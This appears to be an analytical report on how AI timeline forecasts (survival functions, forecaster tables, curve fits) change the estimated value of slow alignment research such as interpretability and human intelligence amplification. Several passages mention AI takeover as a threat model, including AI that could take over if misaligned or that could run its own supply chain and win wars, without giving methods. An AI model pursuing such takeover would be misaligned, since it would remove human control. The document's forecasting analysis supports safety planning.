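# How the shape of AI timeline forecasts changes the estimated value of slow alignment research

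## What is being estimated: the chance that slow research finishes in time

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to check that they do. Some of it is useful within months. For example, developers can use a better test for deceptive behaviour on their next model. Other research programs need ten, twenty or more years to produce anything usable. Whether these slower programs are worth funding or joining depends partly on how long it will be before AI becomes so powerful that nobody could undo a mistake in aligning it.

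That threshold is commonly called transformative AI. Definitions vary, but this report follows Toby Ord, who uses the term in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) for AI capable enough to change civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because people mostly want their plans to pay off before it, as the upheaval will probably disrupt plans that mature afterwards. Slow research therefore has a deadline whose date is unknown.

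Forecasters can provide a timeline distribution, which is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Calculating the value of a slow research program from that distribution takes very little mathematics, but the inputs are hard to estimate.

### How slow is slow?

R is a research program's maturation time, the number of years from now until it yields something usable. Researchers seldom estimate R numerically, and their estimates aren't always for the same kind of milestone.

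Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, has one of the shorter estimated completion times. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, AI that powerful could easily arrive before interpretability is reliable.

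*The Plan* (2021), by John Wentworth, is a more theoretical example. Wentworth works on basic confusions about agency and abstraction, such as what makes something an agent and how minds divide the world into concepts. He estimated that the field would reach a workable paradigm in about five years, put the median for AI at perhaps 10 to 15 years, and gave the whole plan better than even odds of working in time. Four years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reported one major foothold and described the search for the next as wide open and very exploratory. The five-year estimate still had a year to run and concerned a fuzzy milestone, so the update doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that R is hard to estimate even for the person running the program.

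Some programs also have a biological delay. Human intelligence amplification, for example, aims to make some people much smarter so that they can work on alignment or on some other way of avoiding disaster. One route is reprogenetics, the genomic engineering of the human germline. The children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on the subject acknowledges, and money can't shorten that wait.

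More money may not speed up theoretical work much either. According to *A note about differential technological development*, technical fields often advance by building on subtly bad concepts until a new generation has enough machinery, and is young enough, to find better ones. A field that needs three rounds of this will struggle to complete them in five years, however large it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for the ability to halt AI development, says that "decades of dedicated research" may be needed.

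### From a forecast to a value

The survival function S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived t years from now. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival within 20 years, S(20) is 40%. S(t) starts at 100% and never increases.

Now take a program that will certainly need r years. Suppose it's worth V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing if it finishes after. It finishes in time with probability S(r), so

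value = V × S(r).

Ord does this calculation for writing a book. A book needs about five years to have real impact, and Ord's chance of transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5. So S(5) is 80%, and the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline at all. (The example belongs to a larger case for holding broad timelines.)

Two forecasters can give the same median timeline and still disagree about the value of a long research program. Suppose both put the median at 15 years, but one leaves a 5% chance that transformative AI takes more than 40 years and the other leaves 25%. Both would value a 15-year program at half of V, but the second forecaster's estimate for a 40-year program would be five times the first's.

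If R is uncertain, the same reasoning applies to each possible value in turn, and the results get weighted by their probabilities:

value = V × (the average of S(R) over the possible values of R).

For a continuous distribution, the average is the integral of f(r) × S(r), where f is the probability density of the maturation time. For example, suppose transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't already arrived. Then S(t) = 0.95ᵗ, so S(20) is 35.8% and S(40) is 12.9%. A program equally likely to take 20 or 40 years is worth the average of the two, 24.3% of V.

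The same calculation covers programs that never work. A dead end has an infinite maturation time, where S is zero, so a 40% chance of a dead end removes 40% of the value the program would otherwise have.

On V itself, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, states that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. This gap matters less when the question is how a forecast changes the value of a given program, because V is then the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The gap matters fully when someone compares a slow program with a fast one, because V no longer cancels.

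### A worked model: amplified humans against a 5% yearly risk

Benson-Tilsen used this reasoning in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) to ask how much it would help to start a slow plan a few years earlier. The model's deadline is "AGI ruin", meaning that artificial general intelligence destroys the world, and without the plan ruin is certain to come eventually. Finishing in time therefore turns certain ruin into survival, which makes V as large as it could be.

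The plan begins when someone creates a method for amplifying human intelligence. For the next 20 years, there is no chance that the amplified people solve alignment. They then have to complete ten stages of inquiry in sequence, each taking an independent, random amount of time that averages two years. The total time for the ten stages follows an Erlang distribution, and the average time from method to solution is 40 years. The chance of ruin is 5% each year, which puts the median date of ruin about 13.5 years away and the mean about 19.5.

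Say the method arrives 5 years from now. The chance of a solution before ruin is a product of three factors.

- The world has to survive 5 years until the method exists: 0.95⁵ = 0.774.
- It has to survive the 20 years without a solution: 0.95²⁰ = 0.358.
- The ten stages then have to win ten races against ruin. A stage finishes at a rate of 0.5 per year, and a 5% yearly chance of ruin corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.0513. The stage comes first with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0513) = 0.907, and ten wins in a row have probability 0.907¹⁰, or 0.377.

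Multiplying these gives 0.104. If the method arrives in 10 years instead of 5, only the first factor changes, from 0.774 to 0.599, and the product drops to 0.081. The difference is 0.0236 (the post gives 0.023), so starting five years sooner reduces existential risk by a bit more than two percentage points.

| Amplification method arrives in | Chance of solving alignment before ruin |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.4% |
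| 10 years | 8.1% |
| 15 years | 6.3% |
| 20 years | 4.8% |

The post's other results are differences between rows of this table: 0.042 for starting in 5 years instead of 15, 0.018 for 10 instead of 15, and 0.032 for 10 instead of 20.

The 10.4% is the value of having the plan at all, and it depends on the survival function at the completion date. Hurrying the plan accounts for the 2.4 points, which depend on how much probability of ruin falls between the earlier and later completion dates. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb for the value of hurrying is f × n, where n is the number of years saved and f is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would finish.

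*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo about copying human brains into software, gives a second model, which shows when hurrying helps most. It assumes that a moratorium on AI development has a constant chance of collapsing each month and that an emulation takes 12 months to build. Finishing slightly sooner helps most when the moratorium's expected life equals the build time. If collapse usually comes much earlier or much later than that, a small speedup rarely changes whether the project finishes in time. Even in the best case, saving 0.3 months raises the chance of finishing in time by only about 0.9 percentage points.

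The same thing happens on the scale of decades. When Benson-Tilsen lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 3%, the value of starting in 10 years instead of 15 rises from 0.018 to 0.031. The *FAQ* also considers saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50, which is worth about 5 percentage points at a 5% yearly risk and about 1 point at 10%. Benson-Tilsen finds the second figure encouraging, because 10% a year is a very aggressive forecast (its median is under seven years) and reducing existential risk by a percentage point is still a lot. That is reasonable, but the chance of lasting to year 40 falls from 12.9% to 1.5% between the two forecasts, so the case for the plan is much weaker under the 10% forecast, though it hasn't vanished.

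The 10.4% estimate relies on generous assumptions about the research, as the post acknowledges. They imply about a 93% chance that the amplified people solve alignment within 50 years of the method's creation. Less obviously, the forecast's constant yearly risk fixes the whole survival curve, including a 9.9% chance of getting past year 45. Because the plan can't finish before year 25, two people who disagreed sharply about the next decade but agreed about the survival function from year 25 onward would get exactly the same answer. Someone who shared the 13.5-year median but felt sure that ruin would come within 25 years would get zero.

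### When nobody knows how long the research will take

Uncertainty about R often raises the chance that a slow program finishes in time. If the amplified people needed exactly 40 years, a method arriving in 5 years would lead to a solution in year 45, and the chance of being in time would be 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. With the random stages, they still need 40 years on average, but the chance is 10.4%.

The two-point program from earlier shows why. It takes 20 or 40 years with equal probability, for an average of 30, and has a 24.3% chance of finishing in time. A program that takes exactly 30 years has a 21.5% chance. Finishing ten years earlier than average adds 14.4 percentage points, while finishing ten years later subtracts only 8.6, because most of the probability of survival is already gone by year 30. The survival function S is convex here, falling more and more slowly, so by Jensen's inequality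 the average of S(R) is at least as large as S at the average of R.

The effect reverses where S is concave, meaning that it falls more and more steeply. For example, a forecaster might think arrival is very unlikely at first, with the probability per year climbing steadily until year 40, by which time transformative AI is certain to have arrived. The survival function is then S(t) = 1 − (t/40)². A program that takes exactly 20 years has a 75% chance of finishing in time. One that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 years has chances of 93.8% and 43.8%, which average to 68.8%. The average is lower than 75% because finishing 10 years early adds about 19 percentage points, while finishing 10 years late subtracts about 31.

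S is concave where the arrival probability per year is rising and convex where it is falling. If that probability has a single peak, uncertainty about R raises the estimate when all the plausible completion dates fall after the peak and lowers it when they all fall before. If the probability is flat, as in Benson-Tilsen's warm-up example of a 1% chance of ruin in each of the next 100 years, S is a straight line and only the average of R matters, provided that the program is sure to finish within those 100 years.

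These comparisons are between programs with the same *average* maturation time, but the uncertainty about real projects is usually a risk that they will overrun. Max Schons provides an example in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of AI, though with growing doubts because AI is developing so quickly. The emulation memo quotes Schons's guess that the first emulation of a human brain could come by the late 2040s, with error bars of 20 to 50 additional years.

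Suppose the stated date is 22 years away, with even odds of a 30-year overrun. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, research that was sure to take 22 years would have a 32.4% chance of finishing first. With even odds of taking 22 or 52 years, the chance falls to 19.6%. As Jensen's inequality implies, this is still higher than the 15.0% chance for research sure to take 37 years, the average of the two. An estimate should therefore include overruns in the average maturation time before giving a program any credit for being unpredictable.

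### Two simplifying assumptions

Averaging S(R) in this way assumes that the time the research takes is independent of the date when transformative AI arrives. The formula also assumes that a program is worth V if it finishes before that date and zero otherwise.

Wrongly assuming that the arrival of AI and the length of the research are independent can make the estimate much too high or much too low. Suppose transformative AI arrives in year 10 or year 40, with equal probability, and the research takes 8 or 30 years, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the research finishes in time in three of the four combinations, or 75%. If they are linked, the chance changes even though the separate forecasts for AI and for the research stay the same. If rapid AI progress speeds up the research, so that the 8-year case always goes with the early arrival, the research always finishes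 in time. If early arrival always goes with slow research instead, perhaps because AI companies have hired the people who might have done it, the chance falls to 50%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a 2026 argument by Amodei that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If that is also true of slow programs, the independent estimate is too low. The gains are probably uneven, though. Better models might help a great deal with a proof or an experiment on a neural network, but they don't shorten the wait in research that follows children as they grow up.

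The assumption of an all-or-nothing payoff is false for some programs. Amodei says the race between interpretability and AI is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find problems in models. Wentworth expects partial progress on fundamental understanding to be worth more than extra effort on anything else, with 18 to 24 months set aside at the end to build something from whatever understanding exists by then.

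Partial progress is easy to add to the formula by splitting the payoff into milestones and multiplying each piece by S at its own date. Suppose a 20-year program delivers a quarter of its value in year 5 and the rest in year 20. With a 5% yearly chance of arrival, the program is worth 46% of V, compared with 36% if all the value comes in year 20.

An agenda might be useful even if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that "hopelessly incomplete" agendas can still direct the AI systems that take over alignment research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to pursue. In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël granted that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of about ten,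 and worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. Even a tenth is a lot for a very slow program. In the amplification model, if an unfinished agenda kept a tenth of its full value, the total would rise from 10.4% of V to about 19%, and nearly half of it would come from worlds where the research did not finish in time. The amplification plan itself is a poor candidate for this partial value, though, because geniuses who have not yet grown up would be little help in directing AI systems.

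## Choosing forecasts and checking how far into the future they reach

A 20-year program that started now would finish in late 2046. Estimating its chance of finishing in time requires a forecast that gives a probability of arrival by some date around then or later. Many of the best-known forecasts stop long before that. Before using a forecast, it helps to record the event it covers, when the forecaster made it, every date and probability the forecaster published, any conditions that apply, and the latest date with a number attached.

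The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, is a good example of how much a headline can leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the results of the eighth wave appear under a heading that gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI. The full entry is:

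- Event: more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.
- Date made: 20 April to 11 May 2026.
- Median expert answers: 80% before 2100 and, if it happens, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.
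- Condition: the last three dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100.
- Latest date: 2100.

Because of the condition, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance, not 50%, that the panel agrees on AGI by 2050, and a 20% chance that it doesn't agree this century. A footnote to the same post describes the event as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

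### What forecasters have published

The newest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

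Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. They infer from METR's estimates that AI is now speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. Not everyone shifted their forecasts as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even with nobody slowing down.

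For slow research, it matters more that the November headline forecasts stop at the end of 2027. A 35 to 65% chance of arrival before 2028 leaves a 35 to 65% chance of arrival later or never. Someone valuing a 20-year program needs to know how much of that remaining probability falls after 2046.

The AI Futures Project's older forecasts extend further into the future than its newer ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for the automated coder milestone, the point where a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. In *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025), Eli Lifland gave the same milestone a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

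In early 2026, their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His forecast peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but it doesn't reach 90% until some time after 2050. Ord, writing for Forethought, splits this forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The 24% is the chance that such AI won't have arrived by January 2037, and it is much more useful for valuing slow research than the peak or the median.

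Ord's own forecast is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. This means about a 10% chance of arrival by 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126. The forecast is also the closest match to the deadline for slow research, because it is for the arrival of transformative AI itself.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt forecasts when AI will reach "parity", the point where an organisation would be better off firing all the humans who work in some area than going back to AI from 2020. For AI research at the leading company, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. The median is late 2034 for a second, much more demanding milestone, which covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining and manufacturing.

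Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from many people, has an AGI forecast with nearly 2,000 responses. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. The forecast uses a four-part test for AGI that includes robotics.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Published probabilities | Condition | Latest date |
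|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher; AI that beats top experts | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |
| Halstead in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | January 2035 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Last three dates assume AGI before 2100 | 2100 |
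| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, early 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028; 50% by early 2031 | No aggressive policy response | Early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, early 2026 | Parity in AI supply chain and war | 50% by late 2034 | No aggressive policy response | Late 2034 |
| Ord, Forethought, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% by about 2029; 50% by 2038; 90% by about 2126 | None given | About 2126 |
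| Kokotajlo, as reported by Forethought, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2030; 76% by January 2037; 90% after 2050 | Unclear | After 2050 |
| Metaculus, as reported by 80,000 Hours, February 2026 | Four-part AGI test | 25% by 2029; 50% by 2033 | None given | 2033 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | 10% by mid-2027; 50% by mid-2032; 90% by 2085 | Unclear | 2085 |

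The newest forecast stops earliest, at the end of 2027, and the second newest stops in January 2035. Only four rows have a number for any date after 2046, and all four are at least six months older than the November update. Their age matters because most forecasters have recently expected slower progress than occurred (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But dropping the older forecasts would leave none that reach far enough to value a 20-year program. It is therefore reasonable to include at least one forecast that extends past the program's finish date, even if it is old, and not to treat several forecasts from one team as independent opinions.

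### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Slow research benefits if governments or companies slow AI down, so a forecast that assumes they won't leaves out some of the worlds where the research would finish in time. The August and November updates both make this assumption. It's hard to know what the group was assuming before August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that the group hadn't thought much about it and some members were explicitly assuming the opposite. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI, which Greenblatt says may be a mistake.

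To remove the condition, someone has to supply the chance p of a deliberate slowdown and a second survival function for the worlds where it happens:

S(t) = (1 − p) × S(t without a slowdown) + p × S(t with a slowdown).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than 20 years if nobody slows it down, and 40% if somebody does. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance, S(20), is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. Using only the 10% figure would undervalue a 20-year program by almost half.

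Only a long slowdown has this effect. According to news items collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), at the end of November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, while OpenAI called for a slower pace without giving details. Two weeks make almost no difference to research that needs 20 years. These steps matter to the value of that research mainly if they make a pause of many years more likely.

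### Different events or different opinions?

The table mixes events, so some of the spread doesn't reflect disagreement. Even one person's medians for different events can be years apart. Greenblatt's two parity medians differ by about three and a half years. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Greenblatt cites for comparison, has medians of early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Smaller changes in wording matter too. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, but about 26% for full automation, where firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%.

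Different people's forecasts of the same event can differ by just as much. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists January 2026 medians of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland, both for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything. So among people who expect powerful AI within about a decade, the choice of event and real disagreement each account for a few years of the difference between forecasts.

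The much larger gap between them and the LEAP experts is harder to explain by definitions. LEAP's capability test is in some ways easier than Kokotajlo's, since it requires the performance of 90th-percentile professionals rather than top experts, and on 90% of tasks rather than virtually all. That should make LEAP's dates earlier, but its cost limit and the need for most panelists to agree should make them later. Agreement could take a while. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI, and many people would still dispute that.

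Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the wording does have some effect. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be like that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be greater, for a total of 35%. Yet the AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians, but some panelists seem to expect AI to change civilisation before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The panel's AGI dates are therefore probably somewhat late as estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, but the wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 years or more.

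The wording of a question affects late dates most. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so it's unclear why the second date should be 69 years later. Respondents may have imagined jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for reasons other than performance, or they may not have thought carefully about the question. Someone valuing a 40-year program could get a very low or a very high S(40) from the same researchers, depending on the question.

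### Matching the event to the deadline

The right event to forecast depends on who would use the research and when they would lose the chance to act on it. Mowshowitz lists several events that people might be timing, including the development of a particular AI system, AI taking over AI research, visible AI takeover, the point of no return and human extinction. The point of no return is when human decisions can no longer change the outcome for practical purposes, which makes it the natural deadline for most alignment research. None of the forecasts in the table is directly about it, so the best available choice is usually a milestone close to it.

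For example, if an interpretability program aims to build a tool for checking the AI systems that will take over alignment research, developers need the tool before they hand that work over. The relevant milestone is then a superhuman AI researcher or parity in AI research. Human intelligence amplification has a later deadline, because the amplified people can still help after AI has automated research, as long as humans can act on what they find. Greenblatt's second parity milestone is a plausible upper limit for that deadline, since AI that can run its own supply chain and win wars no longer needs human cooperation, though a takeover could well come earlier.

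Getting the arrival date wrong by a year or two matters less for slow programs than for fast ones. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives a 35% chance of arrival in the four years from January 2029, or nearly 9 percentage points a year. Between January 2037 and about 2050, the chance of no arrival falls from 24% to a little over 10%, or about 1 point a year. Choosing a milestone that comes two years too early would therefore lower a program's estimated chance of finishing before arrival by about 17 points if it is due in 2031, but by only about 2 if it is due in 2040.

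That assumes the gap between milestones is short. If it might be long, the choice of milestone matters a great deal for slow research, and adding a typical gap to a median date gives the wrong answer. Suppose the first milestone takes 2 years with 60% probability and 20 years with 40%. The second follows 1 year later with 60% probability or 10 years later with 40%, regardless of when the first arrives. The two medians are 2 years and 1 year, which add up to 3. But the time to the second milestone is 3 years with 36% probability, 12 with 24%, 21 with 24% and 30 with 16%, so its median is 12 years. A 25-year program has no chance of finishing before the first milestone and a 16% chance of finishing before the second.

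Greenblatt makes the same point about real forecasts. The medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median for the wait between the two milestones is about 1.75 years, given research parity before 2035. That condition explains part of the difference, because Greenblatt expects faster progress after the first milestone if it comes early.

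### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. News articles in early 2026 compared that year with newer medians, which made the change in forecasts look bigger than it was.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
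| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 entries subtract the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They said the main reason was that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Many other people's timelines also went from lengthening to shortening around then. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls finishing an explanation of why experts' timelines had lengthened just as a new generation of coding agents began to shorten them. The August update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. In November, the 35 to 65% chance before 2028 put the median for AI that beats top experts somewhere near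 the end of 2027. Over 19 months, the group's medians had moved several years later and then become earlier than they were at the start.

The 90% dates are harder to follow because the April and August updates describe the medians in words but leave most of the tail to interactive charts. The clearest evidence comes from December 2025, when Lifland used his judgement to adjust the output of the group's model. His changes moved the median for an automated coder about 1.5 years later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90% date 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the forecast in both directions. In August, the model's probability of arrival by January 2035 was nearly 90%. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80%, which almost doubled the chance of a later arrival.

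These adjustments are sensible because the model can't include every reason why progress might stall, but they make the tail depend heavily on the forecaster's intuition. The AI Futures Project says it wouldn't confidently extrapolate its main trend for thirty years, although its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond. Even one person's tail can be hard to determine. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6%, yet his early-2026 forecast, as Ord describes it, puts more than 10% of the probability after 2050. The December post uses "AGI" loosely for several milestones, which may explain the difference. For a program due in 2050, using the higher figure instead of 6% would raise the estimated value by at least two-thirds.

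An earlier median doesn't determine how far the tail should move. By April 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2030, two years earlier than in December. The 90% date would have moved from 2085 to 2083 if every date had shifted by the same two years, but to about 2065 if every waiting time had shrunk in the same proportion as the wait until the median date.

The same problem applies to METR's report. Before reading it, a forecaster might have given a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2050. How far that chance should fall depends on how likely the observed speedup was in worlds where AI arrives after 2050, compared with worlds where it arrives sooner. If it was half as likely, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% to 5.3%, and if it was a tenth as likely, to 1.1%. A forecaster who thinks AI could automate most research and still run into a long-lasting obstacle would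 choose a ratio closer to one half, and would value a program due in 2050 almost five times as highly as someone who chose one tenth.

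## Turning a few stated dates into a full curve

Forecasters rarely state the probability for the exact year when a research program would finish. Most publish two to four points, such as a median and a 90% date, so anyone valuing the research must fill in the rest. The usual method is to choose a family of curves with two parameters and fit it to the stated points. The common families give similar results between those points, but far beyond the last one the result depends heavily on which family the analyst chose.

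### Three curves through the same two answers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by year 8 and a 90% chance by year 30. Then S(8) is 0.5 and S(30) is 0.1. Three common families of distributions can match both probabilities exactly.

- Weibull: S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ). Taking logarithms of the two answers gives (8/a)ᵏ = ln 2 = 0.693 and (30/a)ᵏ = ln 10 = 2.303. Dividing the second by the first leaves 3.75ᵏ = 3.32, so k = 0.908, and a comes out at 12.0 years.
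- Lognormal: the logarithm of the arrival time follows a normal distribution, centred here on ln 8. The 90% point of a normal distribution is 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre, so the standard deviation is ln 3.75 / 1.2816 = 1.031.
- Log-logistic: the odds that AI has arrived by year t are (t/8)ᵇ, so S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/8)ᵇ). A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 at year 30, so b = ln 9 / ln 3.75 = 1.662.

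| Curve | S(20) | S(40) | S(60) | S(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Lognormal | 0.19 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Log-logistic | 0.18 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.015 |

A 20-year program is worth 18 to 20% of V whichever curve the analyst uses, but a 60-year program is worth about two and a half times as much under the log-logistic curve as under the Weibull.

The curves separate because they give different chances that transformative AI will arrive in the next year if it has not arrived already. Under the Weibull fit, that chance falls only from 7.5% after year 8 to 6.3% after year 60. Under the lognormal it falls from 9.1% to 3.7%, and under the log-logistic from 9.8% to 2.6%. A forecaster who would take 60 years without transformative AI as a sign that it is extremely hard to build should therefore prefer the lognormal or the log-logistic.

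The three families agree closely at year 20 because they all assume that the probability per year changes smoothly, has a single peak, and steadily declines after it. The peak is at the very start for this Weibull curve and around year 3 for the others. So all three put most of the 40% chance of arrival between years 8 and 30 into the earlier part of that period. The forecaster's two answers don't imply this, and they allow S(20) to be anything from 10% to 50%. For example, someone might expect current methods either to succeed soon or to meet an obstacle that takes about 20 years to overcome, and so put 5% on years 8 to 20 and 35% on years 20 to 30. Then S(20) is 45%, and a 20-year program is worth more than twice what any of the fitted curves would suggest.

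### When the late answer is missing, or doesn't fit

If the forecaster gives only early dates, the fitted curves diverge much sooner. The February 2026 Metaculus forecast, for example, has only a 25% date and a 50% date, roughly 3 and 7 years away.

| Curve through 25% by year 3 and 50% by year 7 | S(20) | S(40) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Lognormal | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| Log-logistic | 0.20 | 0.094 |

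For a 40-year program, the choice of distribution family now changes the estimated value more than sixfold, and nothing the Metaculus forecasters said favours one family over another.

A third date can show that a family of curves doesn't fit a particular person's forecast. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder put the 10%, 50% and 90% dates about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. Lognormal and log-logistic curves are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Lifland's median is 4.3 times as far away as his 10% date, so these curves put the 90% date 4.3 times as far away as the median, at 28 years, or 2054. A Weibull curve through his 10% and 50% dates reaches 90% even earlier, in 2042. All three curves put the 90% date much earlier than Lifland did.

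Toby Ord's forecast has the same feature. His median is about four times as far away as his 10% date, but his 90% date is about eight times as far away as his median. For either forecaster, a standard curve fitted to only the first two dates would badly underestimate the value of slow research implied by all the dates.

### How the survey of AI researchers did it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a good historical test of these methods because the research group AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and others have reanalysed the data. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024, but its methodology FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

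The answers are out of date as forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), in its preprint on the 2023 round, put the 50% date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. Less than three years later, in September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Experts had disagreed even before that. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

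The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The gamma is another two-parameter family, and its tail falls off roughly exponentially, as it would with a constant yearly chance of arrival. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round, describes a least-squares fit, one that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. The analysts then averaged everyone's curves.

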